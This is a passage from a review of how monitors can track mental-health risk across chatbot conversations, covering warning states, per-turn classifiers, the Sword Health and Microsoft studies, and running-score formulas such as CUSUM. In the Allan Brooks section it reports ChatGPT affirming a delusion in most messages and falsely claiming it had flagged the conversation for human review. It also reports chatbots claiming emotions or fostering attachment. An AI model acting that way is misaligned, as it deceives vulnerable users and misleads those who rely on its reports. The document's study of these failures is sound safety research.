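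| Says the urge is back | 0 | Acute |
| Feels calmer again and explains why | Not needed | Settling |

The last step needs only one message because the user has already reached Settling in this episode. Agreeing with the chatbot or changing the subject earns no credit. A sudden, unexplained claim to be fine can earn one credit but can't complete a move.

A rule that makes a state harder to leave than to enter is called hysteresis. Similarly, a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18°C and off at 20°C avoids the constant switching that a single threshold of 19°C would cause. In CARE, one message is enough to enter Acute, but leaving it normally takes two, so a single hopeful remark doesn't end the chatbot's caution.

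Suppose the program wrongly sees signs of recovery in 10% of messages from someone who is still in crisis. If one sign were enough to leave Acute, the chance of leaving too soon within five messages would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If leaving takes two signs, the chance is:

1 − 0.9⁵ − (5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴) ≈ 8%

The two-sign rule keeps people who have recovered in the warning state longer. If half of their messages show recovery, they leave after two messages on average under the one-sign rule and after four under the two-sign rule. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If a program misclassifies someone's dry humour once, it will probably do so again, and then requiring a second sign adds little protection.

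Making a warning state easy to enter also causes false alarms. If a program mistakes 1% of ordinary messages for an acute crisis, it has a 63% chance of making that mistake at least once in 100 messages. CARE avoids most of this problem because it starts tracking a user's recovery only when a scripted crisis or a return to that crisis begins. A monitor for all users would need a stricter entry rule or a second check before taking drastic action.

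Min and colleagues used the states to judge whether the assistant's advice came at the right time. Suggesting long-term therapy to someone in the middle of a panic attack would usually be premature, while offering a breathing exercise to someone ready to arrange counselling would be late. About 21% of the assistant's advice was premature when the user never returned to the subject of the crisis, compared with 15% when the user did. The researchers counted late advice only for users in the last two states. It was most common after an anxiety crisis, at 42% when the user did not return to the subject. Returning to it did not significantly reduce late advice.

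Advice was premature more often in conversations about the crisis (7.4%) than in matched calm stretches (2.3%). The rate was highest, at 18.4%, when the user got upset and then disengaged. Part of that result may be due to the rules, because a user who gives short replies earns no credits and stays in an early state, where more of the assistant's advice counts as premature.

The labels behind these figures are uncertain. Two people checked them and agreed with the program 82.5% of the time on whether a message showed a crisis, and 69.4% of the time on the direction of recovery. The second check was lenient because a checker who would have chosen Open could still accept Rebuilding, so the program's accuracy on the exact state is probably lower.

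### Skipping states and letting them lapse

In CARE, a user can fall from Rebuilding to Acute in one message but can recover only one state at a time. A warning system also needs to let users skip states when things get worse. There is less reason to allow skipping during recovery, because a user who has just stopped talking about suicide still needs more care than someone who never mentioned it.

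CARE lets a user who has relapsed return to an earlier state after one good message, but applies a stricter rule after a first crisis. That may be reasonable for measuring how well advice fits the moment. A live monitor might do better with the opposite rule, because repeated relapses suggest that a short period of calm is not reliable evidence of recovery.

Deciding when a state should lapse is harder. CARE's program isn't allowed to treat the passing of time as evidence that someone has recovered. That rule is sensible for the days after a crisis, but a monitor can't apply it indefinitely. A user who described a terrible night in January shouldn't still get crisis messages when asking for recipes in June. A state also shouldn't end when the user opens a new conversation, because anyone could then reset the monitor by accident.

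As a compromise, a state could drop one level after a period of ordinary use and disappear after a longer one. The designer could count only periods when the person used the chatbot, since absence is ambiguous. Morrin and colleagues point out that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. When a state lapses, the system has stopped acting on old evidence, but this doesn't show that the user is well.

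### An illustration for delusional conversations

The table below applies these choices to conversations in which a delusion may be developing. It is an untested illustration, and its message counts and time periods are guesses that a developer would have to check against real conversations.

| State | Enter when | Leave when | Evidence for the signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No other state applies | Another state's entry signs appear | None needed |
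| Watch | The user raises an unusual idea in at least two messages, such as a secret mission or a conscious chatbot, and the chatbot agrees or adds to it | The user drops the idea, or treats it as doubtful, for a week of normal use | In donated logs, delusional messages tended to follow one another, and chatbots kept up their own. The logs had no comparison group, so harmless conversations may look the same |
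| Concern | The user states the idea as certain and dismisses other explanations, or loses sleep, spends heavily or avoids people because of it | Two separate messages show doubt or a return to routine, in the user's own words. The state then becomes Watch | Interviewers for psychosis risk score a belief mainly on its content and on how firmly the person holds it. Effects on daily life matter too, but a transcript shows them only if the user mentions them |
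| Urgent | One message expresses suicidal or violent intent, or a plan to act on the belief in a dangerous way | Two separate messages give specific reasons to think the danger has passed. The state then becomes Concern | Interviewers can waive their time requirements when symptoms are dangerous. In the donated logs, most automatic flags for suicidal thoughts were correct, but those for violent ones were less reliable |

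The Watch state describes the exchange, because the right response at that point may be only to change the chatbot's replies. The Concern and Urgent states describe the user. Neither requires distress, since someone with a grand mission may feel wonderful. A user can go straight from Ordinary to Urgent.

The Danish man who believed he could protect Europe from tariffs would have shown the signs for Watch once ChatGPT began confirming his ideas, and for Concern once he became certain of them. Contacting politicians endangers nobody, so unless he had also written about some danger, he would have stayed at Concern under this table even while he was roaming the grounds of parliament, shortly before he needed hospital care. A designer could add severe sleeplessness or a complete break from normal life to the entry signs for Urgent, but this would cause more false alarms.

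Fiction causes the opposite error, a false alarm. A novelist writing in a character's voice could produce every sign in the table. To recognize this, the program would need the earlier messages in which the writer set up the story, and even those wouldn't always be enough. For example, one person in the donated logs became attached to a character while writing a screenplay. The program should therefore require more evidence before changing the state when the setting is fictional, but it should keep monitoring.

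### How far the comparison with clinical stages holds

Clinical stages depend heavily on how well a person functions, how distressed they are and how long the symptoms have lasted, all of which are difficult to judge from text. A monitor can count how often a user writes about a suspicion, but not how often they think about it. One user might mention a secret mission only in late-night conversations and forget about it the next day, while another might think about it constantly but mention it once.

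Similar words can also come from different states of mind. Two people might tell a chatbot that they keep seeing the same number. One might be amused and open to the idea that it's a coincidence, while the other hasn't slept and is sure it is a message. Morrin and colleagues draw this distinction between agitated and settled users, and between rigid and flexible ones. They add that patients whose thoughts are hard to follow and seem detached from reality may pose no risk to anyone. A monitor that equated strange language with danger would wrongly flag those patients and miss quiet ones who are in danger.

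Chatbot cases can also develop within weeks, much faster than most transitions to psychosis in the clinical studies. A monitor that required a symptom to recur over a month, as the clinical criteria do, could miss most of the decline. Shorter periods would detect it sooner but would also flag more passing enthusiasms, which the clinical time limits help to exclude.

The reply to these objections is that a monitor's states can be useful without being diagnoses. A program doesn't have to determine whether a user has a psychotic disorder to detect that they have stated an impossible claim as fact and rejected three other explanations. The chatbot can then stop agreeing with the claim, which would be reasonable whether the user is ill, mistaken or joking.

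That reply works well for the milder states, where a mistake does little harm, but it is less convincing for Urgent. Involving another person assumes that the user is in danger, and it matters if the system is wrong about that. Even for the milder states, researchers have to show that the distinctions are useful. As with clinical stages, conversations in different states should tend to develop differently and need different responses. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, note that none of the clinically grounded tests of general chatbots has yet been shown to predict safety or outcomes among real users at high risk.

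Unlike a program reading an old transcript, a chatbot can also ask the user questions. Morrin and colleagues want researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. A chatbot could ask one of these questions before the monitor moved from Watch to Concern. The answer would add evidence that wasn't already in the transcript, though people can hide how they feel from a chatbot.

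## What a classifier can tell from a single turn

In most designs, the rules for entering and leaving a warning state act on the output of a per-turn classifier. Some classify the user's messages and others classify the chatbot's.

### From a message to a flag

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, describe a simple classifier that they built at Microsoft. An existing language model first turns the message into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results, along with a constant, to get a total, *z*. It then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

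score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The developer chooses a threshold, and the program flags any message that scores above it.

Many systems add a second stage, because a large language model usually judges a message better than a simple classifier but costs far more to run. In its version, called a cascade, Microsoft set the first stage's threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of the true examples in the development data. A language model then checks only the messages that score above it. This avoided 73% of the language model's checks on test data and 97% in a sample of ordinary chats, where few messages look suspicious. However, the second stage can only remove flags, so it cannot recover a message that the first stage missed.

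### How much of the conversation the program reads

The reply "yes, tonight" could be about seeing a film or about suicide, depending on the question before it. A classifier that processes one message at a time can't distinguish these cases, so many newer classifiers also use earlier turns.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used 25 classifiers for emotional content to study how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the classifiers the same year. Five of them check a whole conversation for broad themes, such as loneliness or dependence. If one detects its theme, the program runs related classifiers on individual messages, for example to check whether the chatbot has called the user by a pet name. A language model receives the message along with earlier ones, but is instructed to label only the last,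 as yes, no or unsure.

Rath, Armstrong and Gorman go further in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025). Their program checks each user message and each reply for signs that the user is forming a one-sided relationship with the chatbot, using the entire conversation so far as context.

A classifier that reads earlier turns still judges each turn from scratch, with no running score or record of its previous results. It may detect that the chatbot is agreeing with a strange idea for the tenth time, but only if its input includes all ten messages and it weights them correctly. The amount of processing also grows quickly with the length of the conversation. Judging each message in a 1,000-message conversation along with everything before it means processing 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 messages, unless the program stores intermediate results.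 The classifier also normally has no access to last week's conversation.

### Sword Health's test with five psychologists

The most detailed test of a context-reading system comes from Sword Health, a digital health company. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, describe a safety layer that works alongside any chatbot and has three parts:

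- **A classifier.** A small language model reads each user message with all the turns before it, and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others. The developers tuned it to miss as little as possible.
- **A second check.** A larger model, GPT-5-chat, reviews each flagged message and dismisses false alarms such as figures of speech, academic questions and past events with no sign of present risk.
- **A protocol.** If the second check confirms the risk, the chatbot receives instructions for responding to it. The system keeps track of continuing risk so that this guidance lasts over several turns.

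That last feature is already a simple warning state, although it begins only once the system has confirmed a risk of harm.

The second check was much more useful on some kinds of material than on others. The company tried the classifier on single messages from two public collections, one of prompts people wrote to test AI safety and one of Reddit posts about mental health.

| | False alarms, classifier alone | False alarms, with second check | Sensitivity, classifier alone | Sensitivity, with second check |
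|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts | 10.0% | 1.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% |
| Reddit posts | 7.5% | 5.9% | 89.0% | 88.1% |

The second check removed more than four-fifths of the false alarms on the safety prompts, but about a fifth on the Reddit posts, which are closer to what a distressed user might write. The smaller reduction could be due to chance. A second model may be good at recognising figures of speech but no better than the first at identifying which ambiguous posts are dangerous.

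For the main test, the researchers turned posts from the Reddit collection into 200 fictional patients. A language model played each patient in conversations with two chatbots, GPT-5-chat and the open model Qwen3.5-27B, with the safety layer on and off. After removing duplicates and two failed runs, they had 662 transcripts containing 9,348 turns. Five licensed psychologists from outside the company labelled the user's messages without knowing that the study was comparing two versions. All five rated the conversations of 60 patients, and three rated each of the rest. If even one psychologist saw a risk that called for action, the message counted as risky and the whole conversation as unsafe. By that rule, 499 transcripts were unsafe and 163 were safe.

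The detection results come from the 400 transcripts with the safety layer on:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Per conversation | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Per turn | 0.57 | 0.96 |

The safety layer also improved the chatbots' replies in conversations that the psychologists considered risky. A proper reply was one that was clear and proportionate and offered suitable help. The estimated chance of such a reply rose from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for Qwen. The psychologists agreed only moderately about which replies were proper. They did not rate replies in safe conversations, so the study can't show how a false alarm affects someone who was never at risk.

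### How 92% and 57% can both be true

A conversation counts as caught if the system flags any turn in it, while the per-turn score falls with every risky turn the system misses. Suppose the system has a 57% chance of catching each risky turn, and its misses are independent. Its chance of catching at least one is 57% in a conversation with one risky turn, 82% with two, and 1 − 0.43³ = 92% with three. In practice the misses are unlikely to be independent, so the real gain would be smaller. But a mediocre score per turn can still become a good one per conversation simply because the system has more chances to flag a risky turn.

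Extra chances to flag a conversation take time, so how late the first flag comes is more important for a warning system. For the 264 unsafe conversations, the table compares the turn of the first flag with the first turn that any psychologist considered risky. The last row is the total minus the other rows.

| First flag by the system | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the psychologists | 5 | 2% |
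| On the same turn | 146 | 55% |
| One turn later | 37 | 14% |
| Two or more turns later | 55 | 21% |
| Never | 21 | 8% |

The system was late in 92 conversations and early in five. Part of that imbalance comes from how the official start of the risk was set. If three psychologists saw the risk begin at turns 5, 5 and 7, the official start was turn 5, and the third psychologist would also have counted as two turns late. When at least two psychologists thought a conversation was unsafe, they placed the start on the same turn in 61.3% of cases and more than one turn apart in 25.4%, so no system could match all of them.

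Some misses also matter less than others. If the system flags a suicide plan and the chatbot responds well, failing to flag the user's next message may do no harm. The 57% includes such misses. A two-turn delay before the first flag could be serious in a crisis but would hardly matter for a delusion that develops over four weeks.

These conversations were also easier to monitor than many real ones. The fictional patients were told to share whatever was relevant to their story, so a program that missed the first hint would often get a plainer one, whereas a real person might drop the subject. The typical conversation had 13 turns, and only 47 of the 400 had 19 or more. Areias and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in longer conversations, but they acknowledge that they had too few of the longest ones to be sure. A conversation of several hundred turns would also give the program many more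 chances to raise a false alarm, even with a specificity of 0.96 per turn.

### Harm to others and the choice of labels

The system caught threats to other people about as often as self-harm, with sensitivities of 0.92 and 0.91, but its flags for threats were less reliable. The psychologists' labels matched every self-harm label it gave, so the false alarms in safe conversations, about 20 out of 136, must all have been for harm to others.

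The result for threats also depended on how many psychologists had to agree. Precision, the machine-learning term for PPV, was 0.84 for harm to others when one psychologist's concern was enough, but 0.55 when the researchers required a majority. So in roughly three out of ten conversations that the system flagged for harm to others, at least one psychologist had seen a danger but most had not. The results for self-harm hardly changed.

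A threat is hard to judge because the reader has to decide whether it is specific enough to act on. Someone who writes that they could kill their brother may be planning violence or complaining about a borrowed car. Areias and colleagues defend the one-psychologist rule by arguing that missing a real threat could lead to a death. That makes sense if a flag only leads the chatbot to ask a careful question, but the majority figure is more relevant if a flag could lead to a call to the police. Neither figure would hold in ordinary use, where precision would be much lower because far fewer than two-thirds of conversations are dangerous.

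Sword Health has a commercial interest in these results. It paid for the study, employs nine of the ten authors, and has paid the tenth a fee as a scientific adviser. The psychologists were independent and the transcripts are public, which provides some protection against bias, but the classifier's code is private, so outsiders can check the labels more easily than the classifier. The study also tested only risks of self-harm and violence, so it provides little evidence about detecting a delusion in a cheerful user who threatens nobody.

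### Scoring the chatbot instead of the user

Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft avoid judging the user's state of mind at all. They argue that a monitor can't observe psychological harm, because the same affectionate reply may comfort one person and deepen another's dependence. It can observe what the chatbot writes. Their classifiers look for eight behaviours:

- claiming to be conscious, to have emotions, to have a human life history or to have a body (four separate behaviours)
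- encouraging attachment by suggesting that the chatbot needs the user
- presenting itself as a replacement for human relationships
- promising to agree with the user whatever happens
- encouraging the user to violate someone else's privacy

This approach exposes less private information and focuses on the part of the conversation a developer can change. But it can't detect a user in crisis whose chatbot is behaving well.

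The researchers trained the classifiers on about 47,000 synthetic chatbot replies labelled by language models, and tested them on replies that one person had labelled by hand. Averaged over the eight behaviours, the cascade had a precision of 0.86 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.76, compared with 0.80 and 0.78 for the language model alone. The cascade therefore raised fewer false alarms, and it also costs less to run. It had the most trouble with claims of emotion, perhaps because "I'm happy to help" is ordinary politeness and "I'm happy you came back" might not be.

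Companion chatbots' replies are even harder to classify. The cascade's estimated precision, based on a small sample, was 76% on conversations that users of the companion app Replika had posted online. The researchers had excluded from the training material any role-play, where a chatbot may write that it takes the user's hand. The language model on its own flagged more than a quarter of Replika's replies for claiming a body, and many of these were apparently stage directions. Whether those flags are errors depends on whether the user takes the story literally, which no classifier can determine from the reply alone.

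To see whether risky behaviours come in runs, the Microsoft team needed long conversations in their original order, so it used the transcripts behind DelusionEval, the test built from 18 users' real conversations. The test uses 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from these transcripts, chosen because they showed behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or expressing love for the user. It gives a new model the real conversation up to each user message and scores the model's reply. That reply is not added to the history, so every model answers the same messages.

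All the models the researchers tested had lower rates of flattery, delusional content, expressions of attachment and help with harm than the chatbots in the original transcripts. Some were worse at discouraging harm, including one small model that did so in 5% of its replies, compared with 25% originally. Part of the improvement on the other measures comes from choosing excerpts where things had gone wrong. When GPT-4o, which wrote about two-thirds of the original replies, answered the same messages again, its rate of delusional behaviour was 50%, down from 86%. The effect of conversation history is more relevant to a monitor. With 350 extra messages from earlier in the conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. A company that checks its chatbot only on short excerpts could therefore underestimate how often a monitor will have something to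 flag.

Microsoft's cascade flagged 14.9% of 6,237 chatbot replies from these conversations. For ordinary chats, the paper reports a rate of 1.5% for the cascade and 0.4% for the language model alone. These two figures may have been switched, because the cascade flags a reply only when the language model does too, so its rate should not be higher. Either way, the rate was much lower for ordinary chats.

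The flags also clustered. The researchers calculated how much more likely a behaviour was straight after a reply that contained it:

lift = chance of a flag when the previous reply had the same flag ÷ overall chance of that flag

The lift ranged from 3.6 for claims of emotion to 7.3 for encouraging attachment. If a behaviour appeared in 5% of replies overall, it would appear in 18% to 37% of the replies that followed a flagged one. The researchers left out privacy violations, which were too rare to measure.

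This doesn't show that one bad reply causes the next. Imagine ten conversations of equal length, one in which half the replies claim consciousness and nine in which none do. The overall rate is 5%, but the rate after a flagged reply is 50%, a lift of 10, even if each reply in the first conversation is independent of the one before. The choice of excerpts probably adds to the clustering, because DelusionEval looked for passages where these behaviours occurred. A monitor can use the pattern whatever its cause, since two flags in a row suggest a different kind of conversation than one flag does. But nobody has yet shown that these patterns predict harm to users, and Akpinar and colleagues warn against using the flags to judge individuals.

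### What the classifiers found in Allan Brooks's conversation

The clearest real example of repeated flags is Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks, a Canadian man with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the safety of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange took 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. After about three weeks, Brooks gave up the belief with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

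Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcript with Brooks's permission and published an analysis that October. He ran it through classifiers that OpenAI had developed and released with its MIT research. The classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique, as Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

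Adler ran these classifiers months after the conversation ended. There is no public evidence that OpenAI ran them on the conversation at the time, and Landymore notes that the company had not said whether it used them at all. Adler told Fortune that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the problem but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", which could mean that the company ignored the scores or never produced them.

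*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation at the time, but were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress. This is compatible with the Raine family's claim that moderation software scored their son's messages, since software can score messages without anyone searching the results. By November 2025, OpenAI was searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

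When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report the conversation, it falsely told him that it had submitted several critical flags and that a human would review them. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not request a review or see whether automatic flags existed (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*). Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff about the psychological harm, and the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. OpenAI told Fortune that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

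Adler's percentages can't serve as a warning without a rate for ordinary users, which the reports don't give. A chatbot that helps someone fix a spreadsheet may also agree with nearly everything they say. Phang and colleagues designed their classifiers to describe broad patterns of use and checked each one against only a small set of examples. They also point out that counting a whole conversation as positive because of a single flagged message produces more false positives in long conversations. Even so, OpenAI could have worked out a rate for ordinary users, since its study with MIT had already applied such classifiers to more than three million conversations without anyone reading them.

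### Weak scores and scores that nobody combines

Some of these failures come from the turn scores. Sword Health's system never flagged 21 of the 264 unsafe conversations, so counting its flags would not have caught them. Its false alarms for harm to others and Microsoft's difficulty with role-play also come from misreading the text. Combining scores can reduce errors that vary from one message to the next, but if a classifier misreads a novelist's villain in the same way 50 times, adding up the results makes the mistake look more certain.

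A system that keeps only the flags also loses information when several messages in a row score just below the threshold. Sword Health's system might have made some of the 92 late detections sooner if it had carried those scores forward. The study does not report the scores, so nobody outside the company can check.

Even a perfect per-turn classifier would miss harm that consists of repetition. One reply that praises a user's originality is harmless and should get a low risk score. Hundreds of such replies over three weeks are risky for someone who is sleeping less and contacting security agencies. The risk comes from the number and timing of the messages, which a score for one message doesn't measure.

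Brooks's conversation appears to belong to this last group. The classifiers found the same behaviour in most of ChatGPT's messages, so even comparing a simple count with a normal rate might have revealed the problem within days. In Raine's case, if the complaint is right, single messages already scored high enough to act on. In both cases, a better way to combine scores would have made no difference unless OpenAI had also used the result to change ChatGPT's replies or alert someone who could help.

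## Adding up evidence across turns

The monitor has to combine the per-turn classifier's scores into one judgement about the conversation. It can keep a running score, which it updates at every turn so that earlier evidence still counts. The update formula determines whether the monitor reacts to one alarming message, a slow build-up, or both.

### Five formulas

In the table, *x*ₜ is the classifier's score for turn *t*, from 0 (no sign of risk) to 1. The methods come from general statistics, and engineers use some of them to spot faults on production lines.

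| Method | Formula | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest so far | *M*ₜ = max(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ) | One severe message | A slow build-up, and any recovery |
| Sliding average | *A*ₜ = sum of the last *w* scores ÷ *w* | A raised level in recent turns | One severe message among calm ones, and everything older than *w* turns |
| Decaying sum | *D*ₜ = *λD*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ, with *λ* between 0 and 1 | Several worrying messages close together | Mild evidence that continues for a long time |
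| Cumulative sum (CUSUM) | *S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*) | A small but lasting rise above *k* | Repeated scores that stay below *k* |
| Hidden-state model | *p*ₜ = probability of a risk state, given all scores so far | A lasting change from one state to another | Patterns that don't fit the states the designer chose |

The highest score so far never falls, so a user who recovers stays flagged. It is also the same whether a user sends one message that scores 0.6 or fifty.

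With a sliding average, the designer has to choose the window length. Over a 50-turn window, a single jump from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the average by only 0.016. A three-turn window reacts much more strongly, but the jump drops out of the average after three calm messages.

A live monitor can average only the turns it has already seen. *Explainable Detection of Depression Status Shifts from User Digital Traces* (Belcastro, Gervino and colleagues, 2026) smooths social media users' depression scores with a centred average, which includes later days as well as earlier ones. This works for reviewing a history but not for sending live warnings. The method first averages the posts within each day, so a day with 50 posts counts no more than a day with two. This prevents users from building up high scores just by posting often, but it could hide one very bad hour.

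The decaying sum multiplies the old total by *λ* before adding the new score. With *λ* at 0.8, a message loses half its influence in about three turns. Mehta and colleagues used sums of this kind to model the donated chat logs. The weakness is that when every message scores *x*, the total levels off at *x* ÷ (1 − *λ*), or five times *x* here. The total barely moves after about 20 turns, so months of mild warning signs produce about the same total as one afternoon of them.

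CUSUM subtracts a fixed allowance, *k*, from each score and adds the result to a running sum. Scores above *k* raise the sum and scores below *k* lower it, but never below zero. A long calm period therefore can't build up a negative total that hides a later decline.

A hidden-state model assumes that the conversation is in a state nobody can observe directly, such as "ordinary" or "risky", and estimates the probability of each from the scores. With two states, the program first allows for a change of state since the last turn, then takes the new score into account:

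*q* = *p*ₜ₋₁ × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*ₜ₋₁) × *a*

*p*ₜ = *q* × *R* ÷ (*q* × *R* + 1 − *q*)

Here *a* is the chance of moving from ordinary to risky at any turn, *b* is the chance of moving back, and *R* is how many times more likely the new score is in a risky conversation than in an ordinary one. Suppose *a* is 1%, *b* is 10%, and *R* is 3 for every message. If the probability of risk starts at zero, it rises to 3% after one message, 25% after three and 70% after five.

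This model comes closest to the idea of warning states. With more than two states, the designer sets a probability for every move between states. A zero probability of going from Ordinary to Urgent would stop the monitor from recognising a sudden crisis. Estimating these probabilities requires many conversations in which people have labelled the state at each turn. No such collection exists for delusional conversations, and researchers have not shown that those conversations pass through shared phases.

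### A CUSUM example by hand

Suppose the allowance is 0.3, the first warning comes when the sum reaches 0.5, and the second comes at 1.0:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 0.3)

In one conversation, a single message scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. In another, the scores rise slowly from 0.3 to 0.6.

| Turn | Single spike: score | Sum | Slow rise: score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
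| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 (first warning) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 (first warning) |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 7 | – | – | 0.6 | 1.2 (second warning) |
| 8 | – | – | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The spike causes a first warning that lasts one turn. The slow rise reaches the first warning at turn 5 and the second at turn 7, although a per-turn threshold of 0.7 would never have flagged any of its messages. The other formulas rank the two conversations differently:

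| Method | Single spike: peak | Single spike: last turn | Slow rise: last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest so far | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average of the last three | 0.37 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Decaying sum, *λ* = 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 2.22 |
| CUSUM | 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 |

Only the highest score so far ranks the spike above the slow rise. That ranking is right if the spike is an explicit suicide plan, which needs a serious response immediately, not a mild warning that disappears after one turn. A monitor should therefore have a separate rule for single messages and use the running score for everything else.

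The sum can also take a long time to come down. Messages that score 0.1 bring it from 1.5 to below the second warning in three turns and below the first in six. But if the score stayed at 0.6 for 100 turns, the sum would reach 30, and the user would have to send almost 150 messages that score 0.1 to clear the first warning. A cap on the sum, perhaps at 2, would prevent this. A lower threshold for leaving a state than for entering it would add hysteresis. If the first warning began at 0.5 and ended only at 0.2, the warning from the spike would last until turn 5 instead of turn 4.

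### What breaks the sum

CUSUM works best when scores in an ordinary conversation vary independently around a low average, but chat scores aren't independent because each message responds to the last. Suppose 20% of ordinary turns score 0.6 and the rest score 0.1. The average is 0.2, safely below the allowance. The quickest way to a second warning is four high scores in a row. If turns are independent, the chance that any given four consecutive turns all score high is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If a high score is followed by another 60% of the time and the average stays the same, the chance is 0.2 × 0.6³, or 4.3%, which is 27 times as high. Flagged replies in the Microsoft study clustered even more strongly than in this example.

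Long conversations can trigger false warnings. If an ordinary user's messages average 0.32 instead of 0.2, perhaps because the classifier misreads their dialect, the sum grows by about 0.02 per turn. It reaches the first warning after about 25 turns and the second after about 50. From then on, the sum mostly reflects the conversation's length. Even with a well-chosen allowance, a longer conversation is more likely to include a run of high scores by chance.

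Conversation length can also make a poor monitor look good in a test. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) found that in a public collection of 1,800 conversations, every harmful conversation had three user messages and every harmless one had only one. A program that only counted messages would have classified them all correctly, so the researchers used the collection only as a secondary test.

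A change of topic can look like a rise in risk. When someone starts planning a crime novel, their message scores might rise from 0.1 to 0.45. Each message at 0.45 adds 0.15 to the sum, so the fourth triggers the first warning and the seventh triggers the second. The sum may also miss a user in trouble who talks about the same subject throughout. A better formula can't fix either error if the classifier gives both users the same scores.

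### Simple sums against trained models

Software can combine scores within a single reply as well as across turns. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) describes GAUGE, a program that looks for replies that push a conversation towards distress without containing openly harmful words. As a language model writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. GAUGE takes the probabilities of words on an emotional word list and compares their pattern with one learned from dialogues that people had labelled safe or harmful. It needs no second model and adds 2–3% to the running time.

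Park and colleagues tried several ways of reducing the scores within a dialogue to one number, but none separated safe and harmful dialogues well. The average worked best, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The minimum gave 0.64 and the average of the highest few scores gave 0.63. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, reached 0.59.

In another test, GAUGE failed to stop 18 of 299 prompts that were unsuitable for children, compared with 291 for Llama Guard. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this test, which matters because a program that refused everything would have stopped all 299. It also doesn't measure delay. GAUGE may penalise good support as well, because a sentence such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" contains the kind of words it detects. Its results are therefore little help in deciding how to add up scores over hundreds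 of turns.

Mishra and colleagues tested that problem more directly. They generated 1,200 conversations, each with eight user messages. In half, each message looked acceptable on its own, but together they broke a safety policy. The other half were harmless conversations on matching topics. The researchers tracked how far each conversation had moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information the chatbot had disclosed, and whether the chatbot was refusing less often. They then compared simple running scores with CRA-Net, a small neural network that processes these signals turn by turn and updates an internal memory.

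The false-alarm rate in the table is the share of harmless test conversations that scored above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold on separate data to catch 90% of harmful conversations. They built the conversations from fixed phrases, which a language model paraphrased for the reworded version.

| Running score | AUC, original | False alarms, original | AUC, reworded | False alarms, reworded |
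|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest topic drift so far | 0.55 | 67% | 0.62 | 71% |
| Topic drift in a sliding window | 0.54 | 79% | 0.59 | 75% |
| Fixed weighting of three signals | 0.60 | 67% | 0.57 | 73% |
| CRA-Net | 0.99 | 0.8% | 0.83 | 43% |
| CRA-Net, trained to ignore the type of harm | 0.92 | 29% | 0.92 | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the full transcript | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |

The simple scores did little better than guessing overall, but the results for topic drift varied across the three types of harm in the original conversations. Drift identified two types almost perfectly and ranked the third exactly backwards, with an AUC of 0. In that third type, every harmless conversation moved further from its opening subject than every harmful one. Drift measured topic, which happened to match risk in some of the data.

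CRA-Net's near-perfect score also depended on the wording. When the phrases changed, its false-alarm rate rose from under 1% to 43%. The version trained to ignore the type of harm was less affected. On the original conversations, it also raised its alarms earlier, with an average of 3.7 user turns left, compared with 1.8 for the standard version. But it flagged 29% of the harmless conversations in that set, so its alarms came earlier partly because it was quicker to flag any conversation, and the difference in turns overstates its advantage.

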